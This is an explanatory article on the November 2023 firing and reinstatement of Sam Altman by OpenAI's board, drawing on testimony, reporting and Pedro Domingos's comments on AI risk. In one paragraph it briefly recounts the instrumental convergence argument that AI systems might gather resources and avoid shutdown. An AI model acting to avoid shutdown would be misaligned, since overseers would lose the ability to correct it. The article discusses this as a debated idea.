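# Pedro Domingos on the OpenAI Board Crisis of November 2023

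## OpenAI's board, the five days in November 2023, and Pedro Domingos

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Late on the following Tuesday, the company announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only one of the four directors who had removed him. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist who ridicules predictions of AI catastrophe, commented on the affair on X (formerly Twitter). His comments are of interest because he is an expert in machine learning and had no sympathy for the fears that many onlookers blamed for the firing. They are also of interest because readers can check them against the accounts that participants have since given.

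### A business under a charity's control

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most things, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, but a nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares. So they created a new company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019).

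Investors and employees could earn a return from this business, but only up to a cap. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Everyone who invested or worked there signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. A large purple box at the top of the paperwork warned them of this. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

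Microsoft became by far the largest investor on these terms. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* put its latest investment at $10 billion, in return for a sizable minority stake, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put its total pledge at up to $13 billion. Its stake did not give Microsoft control of OpenAI. In May 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected Musk's claim that Microsoft ran OpenAI. According to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*, Nadella said that a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and that Microsoft had a "noncontrolling interest".

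Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf. In most companies, they owe it to the business and its shareholders. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a Columbia Law School blog post, explains that OpenAI's directors owed it to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, which its certificate of incorporation gave as developing and distributing AI technology for the public's benefit. In May 2023, Altman had told senators that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors" (*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*).

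So the directors could dismiss the chief executive without showing that he had broken a law or lost anyone money. They could also make a decision that wiped out Microsoft's investment if they honestly judged that it served the mission. A director who kept a chief executive only because the investors liked him would have been neglecting that duty.

The arrangement has since changed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity has been the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025; it still appoints the company's directors, but investors now hold ordinary stock without a cap.

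### The six directors

On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. Three of them worked for OpenAI:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president of the company and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist

The other three were independent directors, who were not employees and held no shares in the company:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
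- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The board had been larger at the start of the year. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who also sat on Microsoft's board, left in March, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left to run for president. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any other director without warning, so four votes were enough on a board of six. If Hoffman and Hurd had stayed, the same four votes would not have been a majority. The departures had also changed the board's character. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* said the board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, but by November had "arguably skewed away from the latter".

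### From the dismissal to the return

- 17 November (Friday). At noon Altman joined a video call with the directors other than Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired. Brockman learned from Sutskever in a separate call shortly afterwards that he had lost his own seat. Both details come from Brockman's post on X that night, as reported by O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. In the public announcement, OpenAI (2023) explained that a "deliberative review process" had led the board to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. The board gave no example. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and it expected Brockman to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours.

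- 18 November (Saturday). The press reported that Altman was already discussing a return. Microsoft and the other shareholders, whom the dismissal had taken by surprise, had no formal means of ordering one.

- 19 November (Sunday). Altman came to the office to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself holding a guest badge. The talks failed. That night the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became the company's third chief executive in three days. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) noted that Shear had publicly favoured a slowdown of work on advanced AI. In a post written at one in the morning Shear called the handling of Altman's removal very bad, promised to hire an independent investigator, and said he would push for "significant governance changes" if the findings called for them. Around midnight in California Nadella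 (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to lead a new research team.

- 20 November (Monday). OpenAI's staff circulated a letter to the board in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times. Sutskever was one of them, having already apologised in public for his part in the firing. Some of the venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI were looking into legal action. The remaining directors held out and were prepared to find out how many of the signatories would really go.

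- 21 to 22 November. Late on Tuesday in California, when it was already Wednesday on the east coast, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, listed the new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one to stay on from the old board. Altman did not get everything he had asked for. He had wanted a seat for himself, and the old board refused it, as Confino (2023), in *Larry Summers ... just joined OpenAI's board*, reported from the Wall Street Journal.

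The formal handover followed on 29 November. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told the staff that Microsoft would send a non-voting observer to board meetings and that the new directors would oversee an independent review of what had happened.

On the Sunday and Monday, Microsoft's offer came before the employees' letter, so the employees who threatened to leave already had somewhere to go. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for all of them. Many also had money at stake, since OpenAI was weeks away from a share sale that valued it at $86 billion. The signatures of 97 per cent of the staff are good evidence that they wanted Altman back and thought the board had behaved badly, but much weaker evidence about whether the board's complaint against him was true, because the board had not told the staff what the complaint was.

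The letter also alleged that the board had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position was defensible under the nonprofit's own rules, but employees saw it as proof that the directors were unfit to oversee the company.

### The ideas that people blamed

Because the board would not explain itself, outsiders suggested a motive, and the most readily available one was ideological. The argument that followed relied on a few terms.

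Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. It developed around charitable giving, comparing, for example, how many lives a donation saves if it buys malaria nets rather than something else. Part of the movement came to prioritize the risks from advanced AI, reasoning that preventing even an unlikely catastrophe could matter more than anything else a donor might fund.

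Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. A person can take this seriously without being an effective altruist, as Altman did. In May 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to O'Brien, he was still drawing attention to the existential dangers of future AI at a summit of business leaders the day before he lost his job. So the boardroom was not simply split between people who worried about AI and people who did not.

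Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is the view that AI should be developed as fast as possible. The name mocks effective altruism. The view spread on X, where its best-known advocate, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, still posted under the pseudonym Beff Jezos at the time. Adherents tend to regard slowing AI down as the real danger, because delay would deprive humanity of its benefits. They called their opponents "decels" (for decelerationists) or "doomers", a mocking name for people who think AI may well cause a catastrophe.

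Effective altruism was in a poor position to answer mockery in November 2023. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a year earlier, with billions of dollars of customers' deposits missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's most famous donor. By his own account, he had gone into finance to earn money to give away, and FTX's charitable fund had paid for work on the risks of AI, among other things. On 2 November 2023, fifteen days before Altman's dismissal, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Critics who already suspected that effective altruists would excuse almost anything for a large enough good could now cite his conviction.

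Critics were quick to bring up Bankman-Fried's fraud. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a hostile newsletter essay written while Altman still seemed bound for Microsoft, grouped "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and effective altruists together as panic-prone people and went straight on to Bankman-Fried. Even this essay conceded that the groups do not wholly overlap and that the label did not fit every director. The fraud helps explain why so many people found the ideological explanation convincing before anyone had produced evidence for it, but it has no bearing on whether Altman had been candid with his board.

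### Pedro Domingos

Domingos is a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington in Seattle, according to Hachette Book Group's *Pedro Domingos*. He helped start several branches of machine learning, according to IEEE.tv's *Pedro Domingos*, including adversarial learning, data stream mining and influence maximization. Adversarial learning deals with opponents who adapt to the system, as spammers do to a spam filter. Data stream mining is learning from data that arrives too fast to store, and influence maximization is choosing the few people in a social network through whom a message will spread furthest. He has won the SIGKDD Innovation Award and the IJCAI John McCarthy Award, which are among the highest honours in data science and AI.

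Outside the field, Domingos is known mostly for *The Master Algorithm* (2015), which describes for general readers the search for a single learning algorithm that could discover any knowledge from data. The book sorts researchers into five schools, each with its own favourite method (neural network researchers are one), and argues that the final algorithm would have to combine what all five had got right. The book is optimistic about what learning machines may one day do, and Domingos's scorn for talk of catastrophe does not come from thinking that AI is unimportant.

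In his 2024 novel *2040*, a satire of American politics and Silicon Valley, an AI called PresiBot runs for president. The broadcaster Andrew Keen, who interviewed him about the book, was a little surprised that such a respected expert had written it. Keen read it as both a warning about the technical limits of AI and an inquiry into whether AI could make American politics more democratic.

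## What Domingos said about the crisis

There is no known dated text of a post by Domingos about the crisis from 17 to 30 November 2023. So there is no evidence of what he thought the board's motives were, whether he blamed the directors with ties to effective altruism, what lesson he drew for governance, or whether he changed his mind when Altman returned or when Helen Toner gave her account in 2024. His general opinions don't show whether he held the ideological reading, the claim that the board fired Altman mainly because of its members' fear of AI or their effective altruism. Someone can think those fears are silly and still think that Altman misled his board.

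Of Domingos's statements with a known occasion, the nearest to the crisis is a joke about Sutskever's new company, made about seven months later. Sutskever launched the company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024 with the investor Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI employee. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI is Not Open, will Safe Superintelligence be Safe?*, Domingos said the company was certain to succeed, because "superintelligence that is never achieved is guaranteed to be safe".

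Domingos's joke implies that Sutskever's company will not build superintelligence. He may have meant that nobody will, that this company in particular can't, or that a company so concerned with safety would never finish the job. Only the last reading has much to do with the crisis, and even that is about a start-up's chances, not whether a board should be able to overrule a chief executive. The joke doesn't mention the firing, although Sutskever was the director who had told Altman he was out. It also gives no reasons, so it's hard to know how confident Domingos was or what would have changed his mind.

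Domingos also criticized Altman, in the one-liner "In AI, Dario is the Baptist and Sam the bootlegger." Dario is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The line refers to an old story from the economics of regulation, in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same bans because they shut down the legal competition. The natural reading is that Amodei sincerely believes in the dangers he warns about, while Altman supports regulation because it would be good for his business. An ally of Altman's would hardly say this, but the remark is undated, and Domingos could have made it before the firing or long after it. The accusation is also unproven. A company that expects to profit from a rule may still believe that the rule is needed, and Altman had signed a warning about extinction.

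Two other undated remarks concern AI risk in general. In one, Domingos argued that the trouble for "AI doomers" is that their scenarios seem more far-fetched as people get to know AI better. This is a claim about what persuades people, and it could be true even if the scenarios were realistic. In the other, which doesn't address existential risk, he predicted that AI would create "far more security problems than it fixes" but would still do much more good than harm overall.

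Domingos went into more detail in a video interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, where he described AI systems as merely tools. The interviewer asked him about instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Domingos replied that paperclip maximization is silly, referring to a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. His reply didn't answer the argument, which doesn't depend on an AI having such an odd goal.

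He did think the goals of AI systems needed work. He said today's systems spend all their time optimizing a utility function, a numerical measure of how well they are doing. He wanted them to spend half their time learning what that function should be. This is closer to AI safety researchers' concerns than his jokes suggest, since the paperclip story is about a machine that pursues a goal without checking whether it is the right one.

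## What testimony and documents show about the board's motives

Many people held the ideological reading, whether or not Domingos did. The rival candor reading is that the board fired Altman mainly because it could not trust what he told it. The two are hard to separate because a director who fears AI has extra reason to mind if the chief executive misleads the board about it. Evidence that a director cared about safety therefore doesn't settle much. Better evidence for the ideological reading would be a director objecting to what OpenAI was building, or how fast, when Altman had been honest with the board. Very little evidence of that kind has become public, compared with a great deal about Altman's honesty, most of it from people who had fallen out with him.

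### Company documents

When the board announced Altman's firing, it complained about his candor and did not mention safety. The next day Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. But Lightcap was not on the board, and he was trying to calm a company in uproar.

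Emmett Shear's statement is stronger evidence. When he became interim chief executive, he wrote in a post that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He had asked about the reasons before taking the job, and he favoured slowing AI down, so he had no obvious motive to hide a safety dispute. However, he knew only what the directors told him.

The new board then commissioned an outside review through a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, published the following March, they found that the original announcement had given the old board's reasons accurately. The decision came from a loss of trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace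 of development or the company's finances. The lawyers also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer them. They concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", although the board had the discretion to remove him.

The summary of the report weakens the ideological reading, but OpenAI kept the full report private, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. The company also had a commercial reason to tell customers that nobody on the board had been worried about its products. The summary is more credible because it includes points unfavourable to Altman, and because Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

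The wording about "product safety" also doesn't clearly cover a complaint that appears repeatedly in the testimony, that the chief executive gave a false account of a product's safety review. A director could object to that even while believing the product was safe.

D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman, but he was still a director when Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. That is hard to reconcile with D'Angelo having thought Altman a danger to humanity, and not much easier to reconcile with his having thought Altman a habitual liar.

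### Testimony from the people involved

Helen Toner gave her first long account on a podcast, The TED AI Show, in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. As examples, she said he had not told the board about ChatGPT in advance and had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. She also said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes and had lied to other directors to push her off the board.

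Toner conceded that Altman could always produce an innocent explanation for any one incident. For ChatGPT, the explanation is fairly good. OpenAI's staff had seen it as a low-key research preview, and developers had been able to use the underlying model for months. Toner's account of how she found out has also shifted. On the podcast she said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." In testimony for Musk's lawsuit, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she said she first learned of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. She did not hear it from Altman in either version. Toner knew firsthand what he had told the board, but she had also lost her seat and much of her reputation over the firing, which gave her a strong motive to justify it.

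Sutskever's evidence is more useful because he was not an ally of Toner's. He gave a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which Musk accused them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He wrote a 52-page memo, which began by charging that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. He considered "termination" the appropriate action. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors because he thought Altman would make the discussions go away if he found out about them, and he used a disappearing email because he was afraid the memo would leak.

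The lawyers asked Sutskever about several of the memo's complaints, most of which were about management. Altman had told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He had supposedly retaliated against Murati after she gave him critical feedback. One complaint involved safety. Altman had allegedly misreported the legal department's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release.

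The memo is weak proof that Altman lied. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to the other people involved, because it "didn't occur" to him, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the board inexperienced and the process rushed. But these faults matter less for the question of motive, because the memo would have given directors who believed it a reason to fire Altman for lack of candor, even if parts of it were wrong.

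In his deposition, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but not planning it, because it wasn't feasible until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". This indicates that he had made up his mind well before the board asked for evidence. Reuters' headline on his later appearance in court, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), gives the different impression that he was running a long investigation.

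Sutskever had a financial reason to go easy on the company. Heath (2026) reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that he had $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time of the firing. He still had a stake when he was deposed, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But by then he also ran a competitor and had his own part in the affair to defend.

Two passages of Sutskever's deposition support the ideological reading. He confirmed that when OpenAI's executives warned that the company would not survive without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. He also said that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive, Toner most of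 all.

The talks with Anthropic show what some directors were prepared to do on the Saturday or Sunday, but they don't directly show why those directors had voted as they did on the Thursday. The talks could suggest that the board wanted more than an honest chief executive, since that aim did not require turning to Anthropic, a rival whose approach to safety Toner had recently praised. But the board also had a practical reason to want a partner that could run an AI company, because it had just lost its chief executive and might soon lose its staff. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other, and the talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles.

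The main new evidence from the trial in Oakland in spring 2026 was sworn testimony from Murati and McCauley. Murati, who had firsthand knowledge of the GPT-4 Turbo complaint, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Her broader worry was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). The GPT-4 Turbo complaint, the best-known item in Sutskever's memo, therefore no longer depends on hearsay from Sutskever, but it still depends heavily on Murati, who has since founded her own AI company.

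According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: his resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. She had real doubts that the board could trust what he said. She also testified that directors were coming to doubt whether they had meaningful oversight just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". This is about as close as either director with ties to effective altruism came to giving an ideological motive under oath, and she mentioned the fear of AI as a reason for needing a chief executive who told the truth.

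Toner said there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever confirmed what he had written about lying, and said he later backed Altman's return to save the company from destruction. His change of sides in November 2023 is therefore poor evidence that he had stopped believing the complaints.

Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner to persuade the jury that Altman was untrustworthy, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied "I do not think so", DW reported. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late. PC Gamer noted that neither judge nor jury made any finding on the substance of his allegations.

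### What reporters found

Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal published the most detailed account of the firing in March 2025, in an excerpt from her book *The Optimist*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt, describes several incidents related to safety. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board. The summary also describes incidents unrelated to safety, including the directors' surprise at discovering that Altman personally owned the $175 million startup fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

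According to *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Hagey's article, Hagey also reports that Altman responded to Murati's criticism of management by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share the criticism with the board. Mowshowitz suspected that Murati was also one of Hagey's sources. If so, the article and Sutskever's memo are not independent evidence. In his deposition, Sutskever, who had not spoken to Hagey, confirmed her article's claim that he had waited for a change in the board but denied its claim that he had expected employees to cheer.

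People have drawn opposite conclusions from Hagey's reporting. Business Today (2025) listed concerns over AI safety among the reasons the board lost trust in Altman. Mowshowitz concluded that the firing was not about safety or effective altruism at all, and that Altman's allies had spread the story that it was. He worries about AI catastrophe himself, so he has an interest in clearing people like him of blame. His conclusion is also a bit too strong, because a lie about safety approvals matters most to directors who think the approvals are important.

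The dispute over Toner's paper had more to do with effective altruism than any other part of the story did. In an academic paper published in October 2023, Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot and contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had seemed to set off. Altman told her she had harmed the company. Toner told the board she wished she had phrased things better. Sutskever testified that he thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her.

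Altman then canvassed the other directors. In Hagey's account, he told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley had never said. According to The Decoder, Altman conceded that his approach had been "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. People familiar with the directors' discussions told Time that the episode was one of several that convinced the directors they couldn't do their job, but that it did not prompt the firing. Toner has said the press made too much of it.

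Two days before the firing, according to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's leaders worried on Slack that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". A senior executive wrote that the company needed more independence, meaning distance from the movement. Sutskever was in the channel, but by his own account he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, which undercuts some onlookers' conclusion that the discussion turned him against Altman. The messages suggest that effective altruism may have mattered to the crisis as a reason for executives to want Toner gone, whereas the ideological reading treats it as a reason for the board to want Altman gone.

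In April 2026 the New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which they discussed in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. According to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, they had interviewed more than 100 people and seen about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled for the board. The first item on one of Sutskever's lists was "Lying". Some directors took the documents as proof that Altman "could not be trusted" in a job that "entrusted him with the future of humanity", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Only someone with large fears or hopes about AI would describe a chief executive's job that way, but the complaint is still that Altman was dishonest.

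### Four directors, four votes

Two of the four directors who fired Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had clear ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close links to the movement. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Toner joined the same year. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, and OpenAI's lawyer raised the marriage at Sutskever's deposition. McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

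Fortune (2023) could not establish whether Sutskever belonged to the movement, and no firm evidence that he did has appeared since. D'Angelo's closest link to it was a seat on the board of Asana, a software company run by Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. That business connection is weak evidence of what D'Angelo believed.

Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes. Altman and Brockman were opposed, so all four of the other directors had to agree. Toner and McCauley therefore needed Sutskever, who had wanted Toner off the board shortly before, and D'Angelo. Sutskever wrote the case against Altman, probably at D'Angelo's request, so the two directors without clear ties took an active part in the removal.

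The count shows that effective altruists on the board could not have carried out the firing by themselves. Fear of AI may still have been a motive, because Sutskever was very worried about it. A month earlier he had told an interviewer that his new focus was how to stop a superintelligence from going rogue, according to another Fortune (2023) article. Early press reports, based on unnamed sources, described a struggle between his concern for safety and Altman's push to sell products. On the day of the firing, Sutskever told employees that this was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". He also said in 2023 that he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Karen Hao's reporting, as quoted in Fortune (2025).

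Sutskever's remark about a finger on the button implies that he thought the technology was dangerous, but he objected to Altman having control of it and went on trying to build it. The board's first choice of successor, Murati, also fits badly with a plan to slow OpenAI down, because she had helped bring the company's products to market. Shear would have been a more natural choice for directors with that aim, but they turned to him only after Murati had begun working for Altman's return.

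The evidence therefore favours the candor reading, but at least three of the four directors believed that AI could be extremely dangerous, and this probably made them less patient with a chief executive they did not trust. Directors of an ordinary software company might have only warned Altman for the same conduct. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit with safety in its mission could not accept false statements about a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer, whom Musk was paying $1,500 an hour, was assuming facts that Altman disputes. If those facts are correct, however, the directors did not need to be effective altruists to reach the same view.

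## What the episode showed about safety-minded governance

OpenAI in 2023 was an early trial of safety-minded governance, in which people charged with preventing harm from AI have the formal power to overrule a company's managers. Four directors used that power to fire Altman, and three of them lost their seats within days. Some observers blamed the directors' beliefs, others blamed how they handled the firing, and a third group thought no board could have held out against OpenAI's staff and investors.

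### Keeping people who fear AI off boards

While Altman was still out of his job, Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to invest in OpenAI, wrote in an opinion piece in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also doubted that a title like Toner's at Georgetown taught anyone how start-ups work. He preferred to trust founders, conceding that some abuse their position but arguing that the benefits of good founders "far outweigh the risks of bad ones".

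Others were blunter on X, according to *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023). Verdon, the advocate of effective accelerationism, advised people to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of Musk's, wanted founders and investors with "skin in the game" to replace the directors, and he wanted the nonprofit to become an ordinary company.

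A serious argument supports this. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone can justify almost any smaller loss, including the loss of a whole company, to make that slightly less likely. A director who owns no equity doesn't bear that loss. The harm from delay is also easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if an AI doctor had come sooner. Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission suggests that Khosla's worry had some basis.

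But a financial stake gives directors a reason to protect the company, which is not the same as protecting the public. If an AI system does enormous harm to outsiders, shareholders lose at most what they invested. OpenAI's founders put a charity in control partly for this reason.

A rule against directors who fear AI would also be hard to apply. Altman had signed the statement about extinction, so the rule would have excluded him too. Sacks wanted Musk to receive shares in the converted company, although Lichtenberg described Musk as the leader of the doomers. Khosla and Sacks probably objected only to directors who were willing to act on their fear of AI at the investors' expense.

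Their case also relies on the ideological reading, for which the evidence is fairly weak. In 2024 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who writes about AI, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors had shown good faith by letting Altman return when the alternative was the company's collapse. This supports the directors only a little, because even a fanatic could have seen the sense in giving way. If they had refused, the same researchers might have carried on at Microsoft, where the directors would have had no say.

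Domingos agrees with Khosla that fear of AI catastrophe is misplaced, but in his known remarks he doesn't conclude that people with this fear shouldn't sit on boards.

### A reasonable case, badly handled

Casey Newton, the journalist who runs Platformer, thought the directors were right to worry but got almost everything else wrong. He pointed out that Altman was also launching Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency venture that scans people's eyeballs, raising a new investment fund, and seeking billions of dollars for a company that would make AI chips. More chips could speed up AI development considerably, while OpenAI's charity existed to promote caution. Newton saw an obvious conflict there, regardless of what Altman had told the board about it.

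The directors didn't make this or any other case in public, and other statements filled the gap. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", which some employees took to mean that the company was moving too fast. Lightcap and Shear then ruled out safety as the reason, so by Sunday night the staff had heard several possible reasons ruled out but still had no specific explanation for the firing. In Newton's view, this "all but" exonerated Altman and made him the hero of the story.

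The board's secrecy before the firing is easier to defend than its silence afterward, given Sutskever's fear of what Altman would do if he found out. But secrecy kept the directors from sounding out the people whose support they would need. Murati was the only manager who knew in advance, according to Brockman's account in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). Within days she was working for Altman's return. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, which was a bad misjudgment about people who were weeks away from selling shares. A commentary from the business school IMD described "an air of desperate amateurishness".

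The directors may have kept quiet afterwards to protect Murati, the source of most of Sutskever's screenshots. They may also have feared a lawsuit. Still, they could have given an example that didn't depend on her, such as Altman's ownership of the startup fund.

Some effective altruists traced the mistakes further back. They complained that the movement had backed Altman with money and credibility in return for a board seat without good reason to trust him, had rarely criticised him in public, and had then supported a surprise attack that gave him no chance to respond. They disagreed about whether effective altruists should get better at politics or do less of it.

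Newton doubted that openness would have saved the board. He wrote that it "was never going to win a fight" with Altman, however well it communicated, because ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought for most employees. If he was right, the board's poor handling of the crisis made its defeat more humiliating but didn't cause it.

That may be too pessimistic. Sutskever and Murati both signed the employees' letter, and their colleagues didn't know the two had supplied most of the case against Altman. Some might have hesitated to sign if they had known. Many of the allegations have since become public and Altman still runs the company, which suggests that disclosure isn't enough by itself, although this disclosure came after the directors most likely to act on it had left.

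### How staff and investors overpowered the board

In the summer of 2023 Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The board did formally have that power, but Marcus thought the events of that November showed how little it meant in practice. Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman makes tech expert Gary Marcus* that Marcus felt the tail had "wagged the dog", because a business that was supposed to serve the charity had set about removing the charity's directors.

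The pressure came partly from OpenAI's need for cash. A former employee described the company to Newton as "a money incinerator", and ChatGPT was far from profitable. Microsoft had paid only part of the money it had pledged, and OpenAI also relied on it for computing power. The journalist Jeremy Kahn, whom Marcus cited, called the structure "basically a time bomb", because this dependence gave Microsoft a kind of control that was not written into any governance document.

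Employees also had good reason to sign the letter, even if they had no opinion about Altman. The planned share sale would have let them turn their stakes into cash. If Altman stayed away, the buyers might withdraw, and an employee with shares worth $2 million on paper might never get that price. Until Sunday night, resigning in protest meant risking those shares and having to find another job, but Microsoft's offer then removed much of the risk. As more colleagues signed, staying became less attractive, because an OpenAI without most of its researchers would have had little to sell.

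The directors kept their legal authority over OpenAI but risked losing all of its employees. The employees also wanted Bret Taylor and former director Will Hurd as new lead independent directors, and by the end of the next day Taylor was the incoming chairman.

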